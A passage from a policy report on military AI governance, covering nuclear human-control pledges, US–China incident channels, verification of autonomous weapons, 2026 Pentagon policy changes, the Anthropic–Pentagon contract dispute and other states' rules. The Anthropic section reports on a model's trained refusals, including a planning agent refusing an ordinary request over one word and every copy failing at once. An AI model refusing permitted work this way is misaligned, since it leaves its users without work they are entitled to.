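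The number of supporting states has fallen by nearly half, but support for responsible military AI may not have fallen as much, because the three documents differ. A government might have signed a vague call in 2023 and refused a more detailed list in 2026 without changing its mind. These differences explain the absence of the United States less well, because it had supported both earlier texts. The two countries with the most advanced military AI both declined to sign in 2026, even though a voluntary declaration is the easiest kind of promise for a state to make.

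### Human control of nuclear weapons

In Lima on 16 November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. Russia has not joined either statement.

The Lima statement concerns the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the earlier commitment covers every action critical to "informing and executing" such a decision. The earlier commitment therefore also applies to the information on which a president acts.

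If an AI system misclassifies a satellite launch as a missile attack and a president has six minutes to respond, a person still makes the decision, which satisfies the Lima statement. But if every adviser relies on the same system, the president has little more to go on than the Patriot crew who saw one icon. Petrov, by contrast, had his own grounds for doubting the Soviet warning in 1983. A useful commitment would therefore require at least two warning sources that share neither sensors nor models, as well as a person who makes the final decision.

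Even a promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control can be difficult to secure. The first version of the American declaration, in February 2023, included this promise, but the November version left it out. In late 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command and control, but most nuclear-armed states did not support it.

Outsiders cannot verify any of these promises. No state will let a rival inspect its nuclear command system, because the inspection might reveal how to disable it. But nuclear powers have a strong interest in keeping the promise to leave the launch decision to humans, since a leader who hands that decision to a machine gives up power as well as safety. A state is more likely to break the spirit of the promise by automating warnings and planning bit by bit, without ever deciding to automate the launch.

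### The American–Chinese talks of 2026

U.S. and Chinese officials held a first round of government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides planned another exchange by November.

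An incident channel is probably more useful than another statement of principles, because it can help after something has gone wrong. Its value to armed forces will depend on whether it covers military systems, how soon each side has to report, and whether the person who answers can reach a commander. Communication lines have failed to reach senior officials before, as when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

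Even when a call goes through, the other side may not believe it. Suppose an American patrol drone sinks a Chinese one, and Washington calls to blame a software fault. A government that had ordered the attack would say the same. The caller can make the claim more credible by doing something an attacker would avoid, such as grounding every drone with the same software for 24 hours or pulling them back by 50 kilometres. The other side can observe this without seeing any code. The precaution would also protect the caller, because the other drones may well have the same fault.

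The two governments could agree on such steps in advance. A short list might define what counts as an incident, set a one-hour deadline for the first call, and name the systems the responsible side would withdraw while it investigates. Within that hour, the investigators would only need to tell the other side that nobody had ordered the attack and what they had already stopped, even if they did not yet know the cause.

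### An agreement on autonomous incidents

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in 2021. They modelled it on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after years of collisions and dangerous manoeuvres between their ships. The 1972 agreement prohibited simulated attacks on the other side's ships, required clear signals and set up regular meetings to discuss incidents. It didn't limit how many ships either side could have, which made it much easier to accept.

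An agreement for autonomous systems could follow the same approach. It might require rival patrol drones to stay a minimum distance apart, show a signal that identifies them as uncrewed, and keep out of certain areas. States could also agree that an uncrewed vessel will not fire to protect itself. Such a vessel can be replaced and has no crew to protect, so a captain's usual reason for shooting first does not apply.

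Patrol robots that fire an average of 0.4 shots for each one they receive can end an accidental clash on their own. But if the other side's robots fire two shots for each one they receive, the restrained side receives ten shots for the five it fires. If an agreement brings both sides down to 0.4, each full round of return fire multiplies the shooting by 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The side that fired by accident then fires 1/(1 − 0.16), or about 1.2 shots, and receives about 0.5. The average clash shrinks from 15 shots to fewer than two, and the side that was already restrained is no longer at a disadvantage.

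| Shots in reply: side A / side B | Multiplier per round | Average total after one accidental shot by A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 / 0.4 | 0.16 | 1.7 |
| 0.4 / 1 | 0.4 | 3.3 |
| 0.4 / 2 | 0.8 | 15 |
| 0.4 / 2.5 or more | 1 or more | No limit until ammunition or orders stop it |

The table also shows how much cheating side A could tolerate. If B secretly programs its robots to fire two shots for each one they receive, A is worse off than under honest mutual restraint, but the clash still ends. A's restraint fails to contain the clash only when B's robots fire 2.5 shots for each one they receive. Such an agreement can therefore work despite some cheating, unlike a ban under which one hidden weapon might decide a war.

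These rules do not help against a planned attack, and an enemy could use them as cover, such as by sending a drone that shows the agreed signal and then attacks. Navies faced the same problem with false signals long before AI. The usual answer is that a state that does this once cannot expect anyone to trust the signal again.

### What outsiders could verify

A treaty that limited an autonomous weapon's software would be very hard to verify, because an update after an inspection could let a drone attack without the human approval it previously required. Wreckage provides some evidence. Ukrainian investigators examined Russian drones that had no antennas and so could not have received commands in flight. But an antenna would not prove that a person had approved the attack.

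Some obligations are much easier to check than others:

- **Procedures.** A state can show that it has a legal review office, a rule for suspending weapons and people trained to apply it, without revealing any test results.
- **Physical safeguards.** Inspectors could test whether a timer or shot counter really cuts the firing circuit. An army could remove it later, but it would have to modify each weapon by hand.
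- **Behaviour.** If rival patrols meet 300 times without a shot, the rule of three puts the chance of shooting at a similar encounter below about 1 in 100, with 95 percent confidence. Both sides can count encounters without inspecting anything.
- **Records.** Investigators could check after an incident whether a person approved an attack, provided that the state had kept the log and could not alter it.

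The last of these may be the most promising for proving human control. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested in 2013 that states keep sealed records of their engagements and use cryptographic codes to show that nobody had changed them. A state could compute a short code from each day's log and deposit it with a neutral body. The code would reveal nothing about the operation, but if the state later released the log, anyone could recompute the code and check it against the deposited one.

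This would make it much harder to invent an approval after an attack had gone wrong. It would not stop an army from recording a false approval at the time, or from refusing to release the log. It also would not show whether the officer who pressed "approve" had 20 minutes or two seconds, unless the log included the times and what was on the screen.

Peaceful encounters can also mislead, because an army can change the settings on its systems when a war begins. They are most useful for preventing an accidental clash in peacetime, when both sides have the most reason to cooperate. Wartime verification would have to rely mainly on wreckage, survivors' accounts and whatever logs a government chose to release.

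The CCW's mine protocol relies on annual reports and meetings and has no inspectors. A protocol on autonomous weapons could copy this fairly cheaply, and also require states to keep logs and report how many weapons they had reviewed, rejected or withdrawn. The states that insisted in September on purely internal investigations would probably resist even these requirements.

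## What individual states require of their own forces

A state that refuses foreign inspectors can still impose strict rules on its own forces. The United States has published more of its rules than most military powers, and during 2026 it changed many of them to get AI into service faster.

### The American changes of 2026

On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon issued three coordinated memoranda. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), written by the law firm Holland & Knight for defence contractors, describes them as an "AI-first" agenda at wartime speed. One of the three is the Department of War's AI strategy (2026), which Hegseth signed and addressed to senior leaders and combatant commanders.

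The strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Directive 3000.09 is departmental policy, not statute, so the board's power, read literally, extends to the directive's testing rules, which the directive's own waiver for urgent military need does not mention. The Pentagon must tell Congress about any waiver issued under the directive, but it could argue that a waiver from the board does not count as one. No such case is publicly known.

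The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required him to review it every year. According to Segye Ilbo, the new text was still not public in late September, and none is known to have appeared by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished the revision without publishing it. The defence committees should know which, because the law entitles them to an explanation within 30 days of any change, but everyone else has to rely on the 2023 version.

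The memorandum partly indicates what the update should contain. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". If the new directive adopted this demanding standard, testers would have to find out how a munition behaves outside the conditions it has been tested in, where its performance is most likely to drop suddenly. The memorandum also orders standard testing methods within 120 days and, if Congress provides the money, a test range for AI.

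It directs agencies to buy from several suppliers, which reduces the risk that one faulty model affects everything. But it also calls for AI technologies to be made available across the national security agencies for several missions where possible, which increases that risk. It defines "AI incident response" but never uses the term, though a classified annex may.

The memorandum also rescinds the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security and its associated guidance, which had listed prohibited uses of AI, including removing people from actions critical to a president's decision on nuclear weapons. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the American privacy group EPIC, accuses the administration of paying lip service to constitutional rights and civil liberties. "Removing Guardrails" is a fair description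 of what happened to the old prohibitions but a less fair one of the approach to testing, since the new memorandum calls for quite a lot of it, though mostly in documents that people outside the government may never see.

Hegseth has also reorganised the offices that buy drones. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) says that by early July he had created a portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems who reports directly to senior leadership. A manager who oversees many programmes is well placed to notice when several drones use the same recognition model. But the manager's job is presumably to get drones into service, so somebody else should decide whether they are safe.

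A memorandum on defences against drones, signed on 28 September, shows most clearly how the Pentagon wants approvals to work. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* sets out its main rules:

- Officials must treat delay as an operational risk.
- Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the information they need.
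- A service may not repeat another's safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
- An official who refuses a request must give reasons in writing and send them to a joint task force.
- If an official has not acted after 30 days, the requester notifies Hegseth's office.

Much of this is sensible. Ten days is enough for a lawyer to review a complete file, and a base under drone attack can't wait for four services to repeat the same test. The memorandum also allows interim approvals when testing indicates low or manageable risk (ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). Such an approval is a good way to learn about a new system if it covers few copies and expires soon.

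An official with doubts will find it easier to approve, though, because refusing requires a signed explanation and the published summaries describe no similar duty for approving. Shared approvals also spread mistakes. If the first service tested a gun in a desert and missed its trouble with flocks of birds, every later user relies on an approval with the same gap, unless somebody argues that a coastal base is a different use. Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memorandum in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

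The largest change, an Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth announced on 30 September, is still only planned. This four-star headquarters would bring the forces' scattered drone efforts together. An internal memorandum obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*) calls for a commander to be nominated by 7 January 2027 and a first operational capability by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs legislation, but the memorandum says that without legislation the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

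Such a command could collect incident reports from every unit and ground a faulty drone model everywhere on the same day. No American organisation is clearly responsible for doing this now. But the command's approved mission is to build cheap drones quickly and in large numbers. Congress could grant the new powers only on condition that there is an independent safety office, and it will have more leverage before it passes the law than afterwards.

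### Anthropic and the Pentagon

If a government relaxes its own rules, a supplier might try to impose limits through its contract. Anthropic's attempt to do this is the best available test of whether it can work.

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. That September it demanded the model for "all lawful uses", according to the company's court petition as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Talks over a planned $200 million deal broke down, and on 4 March 2026 Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, which barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

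The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and commanders decide how to fight within the law, and that no company should have a veto over them. It also objects on technical grounds, because restrictions that Anthropic trained into Claude had stopped the model from doing things government users asked for. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the majority opinion, in which Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that the department could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" as expected.

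Anthropic argues that Congress wrote the supply chain law to target hostile foreign actors, that Hegseth bypassed the law's procedures, and that the designation was retaliation for what the company had said about AI safety. It also says the technology isn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

The company challenged two designations under different laws, and the courts disagreed.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
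|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Result | Struck down | Upheld, 2–1 |
| Main reason | The department violated Anthropic's freedom of speech | The department excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views |
| Effect | Civil agencies and contractors may go on working with Anthropic | Claude stays out of the department's systems and contract work |

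Much of the dispute was about the meaning of "manipulate" in the second law. According to the petition, the majority took it to include arranging, operating or controlling a system, so the company's motives did not matter. That reading puts a supplier that openly builds in a safety limit in the same position as one that hides a back door. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had been worried about sabotage by foreign adversaries. She warned that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

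The Pentagon's technical worry is serious, because a trained refusal can itself cause a sudden failure. A planning agent might help with 50 requests and refuse the next because of one word in it, and every copy of the model might refuse on the same day. But testers can look for refusals as they do for other failures, and Anthropic had announced the two uses it would not support. Removing the refusals also would not make the model better at telling a rocket launcher from a bus. The Pentagon could have avoided both problems by keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons, though it would then have had to follow the limit it objected to in principle.

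The ruling also leaves the Pentagon with technical work. The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products by early October, including in the Maven Smart System. A different language model makes different mistakes, so replacing Claude in a targeting system calls for thorough retesting, whatever the legal reason.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample. Anthropic could also turn to the Supreme Court, according to Business Today's *DC appeals court Pentagon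 blacklist against AI startup Anthropic. What it means?*.

For now, a supplier's terms limit an army only as long as the army accepts them. The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's policy for some months, and when it no longer wanted to, it could use models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. The June memorandum goes further by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which forces depend, or materially change one without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, with exceptions of up to a year.

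The rule against unapproved changes is good because a silent update can introduce new errors into every copy at once. The rule against disabling is harder to judge. No army wants a company to switch off its software during a battle, but the company may be the first to learn of a dangerous flaw, through its civilian customers, and could then only warn the government and hope it acts. A Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers could help.

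Anthropic's two conditions were also narrower than they appeared in the public argument. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company did not know whether the forces had used Claude in connection with the school strike in Minab, but that such a use would not have crossed its red lines. A contract that banned only autonomous weapons would not have restricted decision support.

### Britain's JSP 936

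Britain's main document is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. This Joint Service Publication is an internal rulebook for both the ministry and the armed forces. It puts into practice five ethical principles from 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability.

JSP 936 is much broader than the American directive because it covers all AI throughout its life. It requires an assessment of a program that lists buildings to strike, even if the program runs on a server at headquarters, and of an AI agent that moves spare parts.

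The rulebook requires each major defence organisation to have a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for how the organisation applies the principles. Project teams assess a system's ethical risks alongside its safety and legal risks, and record who is responsible for each one. More serious risks need approval from more senior people, and the most serious cases can go to ministers.

Named ownership of risk is a strength. If one officer had owned the risk of outdated target files, the analyst who noticed changes at the Minab site would at least have known whom to tell. But a risk owner may see only one project. Ten project teams could each accept a small risk from the same commercial model, and no one would own the risk that all ten systems fail together. JSP 936 has no known limit on how many systems may depend on one model.

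As a party to Additional Protocol I, Britain must conduct separate legal reviews of new weapons under Article 36. Military lawyers at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, a defence think tank, carry out these reviews. The Ministry of Defence has described the procedure publicly but doesn't publish the results.

People who work in British defence must follow JSP 936, but Parliament did not pass it and the Ministry of Defence can rewrite it. It is no stronger than the American directive in this respect, and arguably weaker, because no British statute requires the ministry to explain changes to Parliament.

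### NATO's principles

NATO adopted six principles of responsible use with its first AI strategy in 2021 and kept them when it revised the strategy in 2024. They are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability matters most for unwanted autonomous behaviour because it requires that people can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

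The allies have committed to these principles, but each government decides whether its own systems comply, and NATO can't inspect a member's drones or order it to withdraw one. A Data and AI Review Board, on which the allies are represented, helps to turn the principles into practical tools and standards. The revised strategy also calls for an alliance-wide network for testing and evaluating AI.

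NATO has more control over what it buys for itself. In 2025 it acquired a version of the Maven Smart System for its operational headquarters. The purchase was a chance to write its principles into the contract, for example by requiring the system to show the age of each piece of intelligence. The contract isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether it includes such terms. The purchase also means that American and NATO staff may rely on closely related software in the same crisis. If both versions made the same error, each headquarters could mistake the other's matching result for independent confirmation.

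### Civilian AI laws that stop at the barracks

The European Union's AI Act, the most detailed AI law in force, exempts AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever supplies them (Article 2(3)). If a company sells the same image-recognition software to an army and a police force, the Act covers only the police version.

The usual justification for the EU AI Act's military exemption is that defence is a national responsibility and that international humanitarian law is the more suitable law. This explains why the Act's rules for hospitals and employers should not apply to a missile, but not why member states need no similarly detailed rules of their own. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has a comparable exemption, and Ukraine's digital ministry said in 2024 that its planned AI regulation would leave out defence.

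### Russia and China

In 2022, Russia's defence ministry approved a concept for developing and using weapons with AI. Russian diplomats have referred to it, but the ministry has not published the full text. Russia's papers for the CCW list several ways to keep a weapon under human control, such as limiting its targets, area, duration and scale of use, testing it under realistic conditions, and intervening or deactivating it in time. The ICRC asks for similar measures, but Russia would let each state choose which ones to apply.

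China has explained its views in position papers, most usefully a 2022 working paper for the CCW. The paper describes an unacceptable autonomous weapon as one that is lethal, acts without human intervention throughout its mission, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and can learn to exceed what people expected of it. If a weapon must have all five features, the definition covers almost nothing, since adding an off switch would exempt a weapon. The paper describes an acceptable weapon as one that people can suspend at any time, a test that a munition without a radio link would fail. Many real weapons therefore fall between the two categories.

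None of this is an order to Chinese troops. China has binding rules on testing military equipment in general, which took effect in February 2022. They cover performance trials, trials under combat conditions and checks on equipment in service. State media summarised the rules, but no public version shows how they apply to a trained model. China has no publicly known equivalent of Directive 3000.09.

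### Israel, India, South Korea and Ukraine

Israel has not joined Additional Protocol I but has told other states that it reviews new weapons. It has published no general directive on military AI. In a 2024 statement about its targeting software, the Israeli military said that such systems are tools for analysts, who must examine each target independently. A military fact-finding body looks into exceptional incidents, whether or not they involve AI.

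India, also outside the protocol, launched a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in its armed forces in October 2024. It is based on reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. The framework gives developers and evaluators useful guidance, but it does not appear to stop a commander from fielding a system that scores badly.

South Korea's general law on defence acquisition requires new weapons to be tested. The country has published no order specifically on autonomous weapons, although it makes armed sentry robots and has hosted one of the REAIM summits.

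Ukraine probably has more experience with AI-guided drones than any other state except Russia, but has published very little about its rules for them. Under its wartime procedures, a new drone can go from trials to the front within weeks. No public document sets an error rate at which units must stop using a drone.

### The rules side by side

In the table, "binding" means a treaty, a law or an order that the forces must follow, even if the government that issued the order can change it. "Policy only" means guidance, a political commitment or a statement of position. "General" means a rule for all weapons or incidents that does not mention AI. "Not found" means no public document is known, though a secret one may exist.

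| State | Scope | Legal review | Testing | Operational limits | Supervision | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Binding, weapons only (3000.09) | Binding (3000.09) | Binding (3000.09) | Binding, no fixed maximum (3000.09) | Binding (3000.09) | Binding for monitoring only (3000.09) |
| Britain | Binding, all defence AI (JSP 936) | Binding (Article 36) | Binding (JSP 936) | Binding, no fixed maximum (JSP 936) | Binding (JSP 936) | Binding for monitoring only (JSP 936) |
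| China | Policy only (2022 paper) | Binding (Article 36) | Binding, general (2022 testing rules) | Policy only (2022 paper) | Policy only (2022 paper) | Not found |
| Russia | Policy only (2022 concept) | Binding (Article 36) | Policy only (CCW papers) | Policy only (CCW papers) | Policy only (CCW papers) | Not found |
| Israel | Not found | Policy only (CCW statements) | Not found | Not found | Policy only (2024 statement) | Policy only, general (fact-finding body) |
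| India | Policy only (2024 framework) | Not found | Policy only (2024 framework) | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| South Korea | Not found | Binding (Article 36) | Binding, general (acquisition law) | Not found | Policy only (A Coruña document) | Not found |
| Ukraine | Not found | Binding (Article 36) | Binding, general (wartime procedures) | Not found | Policy only (A Coruña document) | Not found |

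The United States is listed under operational limits because it requires a weapon to finish its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If the weapon can't, it must stop or request further input. The commander sets the time and area limits, as in Britain.

The requirements in the last column are the weakest. Even the two states with binding monitoring rules have no published threshold at which a system must leave service. Legal review looks strongest, but mainly because of a 1977 treaty that was not written with neural networks in mind.

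### Evidence of compliance

A full row in the table shows what a government has written down. It is much harder to find out whether its forces comply.

The United States has the fullest row in the table and also the most evidence of gaps, including cuts at the test office and a senior review that no weapon had gone through by 2019. Auditors, journalists and members of Congress found these gaps because American law gives them some access. Nobody has comparable access to the Chinese or Russian forces, so the evidence doesn't show that American practice is worse than elsewhere.

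There is a little physical evidence about Russia. Its CCW papers include timely deactivation among the methods of control, yet its drones without antennas can't receive an order to stop. This doesn't strictly break a Russian rule, since the papers let each state choose its methods. Such a drone would instead need tight limits on area and targets, and the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia doesn't suggest that the drone's operators had set any that protected civilians.

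Israel's official statement conflicts with the disputed early reports about Lavender, and only Israel's own records of who looked at what, and for how long, could settle the matter. Britain does not publish how many systems it has assessed or rejected under JSP 936. Ukraine must have extensive data on how its drones fail, but it has good reason not to share it during the war.

### Do strict rules cost military advantage?

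Governments mainly justify loosening their rules by the need for speed. "Speed defines victory in the AI era", Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said when the January strategy came out. An army that changes its jamming methods every few weeks can make an opponent's weapon useless before a slow review ends. An enemy may also have no reviews, and soldiers can die because a defence that would have saved them was still awaiting approval.

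The opposing argument is that an unreliable system is itself a military disadvantage. For example, no review had ever taken the Patriot out of a war, but in Hawley's view the Hornet accident effectively did so in 2003.

Both arguments can be right, and a rough calculation shows when. Suppose a new munition would save an army *v* vehicles a week, and a review takes *d* weeks. The review then costs *dv* vehicles. Suppose also that a new munition has a probability *q* of a serious shared flaw, that the flaw would cost *L* vehicles, and that the review finds a fraction *f* of such flaws. On average the review saves *qfL* vehicles, so it is worth having if

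*qfL* > *dv*.

If one new type of munition in ten has a flaw that would lead to the loss of 200 vehicles, and a review finds half of these flaws, the review saves an average of 0.1 × 0.5 × 200 = 10 vehicles per type. If the munition would save two vehicles a week, each week of review loses two vehicles by delaying its use. A review therefore does more harm than good if it takes longer than five weeks, and an eight-week review would lose 16 vehicles.

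Nobody knows these numbers precisely, but the formula is still useful. In peacetime *v* is close to zero, so an army that is filling its warehouses has time for a long review, and the argument for speed is weak. Most American purchases fit this description, but those for a base under drone attack do not. In Ukraine *v* is high, and a short review that finds the worst flaws is better than a thorough one that ends after the enemy has changed its jamming. The Pentagon's counter-drone memorandum is right to count delay as a risk, but striking the right balance also requires estimates of *q* and *L*, which officials will find hard to make if the testers who could supply the figures have left.

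Ukraine's drones have been very effective without detailed rules, partly because its units get a form of testing that no peacetime army has. They see failures within days, tell the manufacturer, and often receive a corrected version within weeks. Most of their drones also carry small warheads, which keeps *L* low for each mistake. An army that copied the quick approvals without the constant feedback, and then bought ten thousand identical drones for a war that might begin years later, would take on the risks of the Ukrainian approach with few of the conditions that make it work.

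The argument from advantage also applies much more strongly to some rules than to others. Keeping a log of software versions and a record of which weapons share a model creates almost no disadvantage in battle, and an army needs the second record anyway to repair its weapons quickly. Requiring three senior signatures for each substantial update can be a serious disadvantage when the enemy adapts every month. A government that is short of time could drop the approval rules and keep the record-keeping rules, but a board that can waive any non-statutory requirement has no particular reason to distinguish between them.
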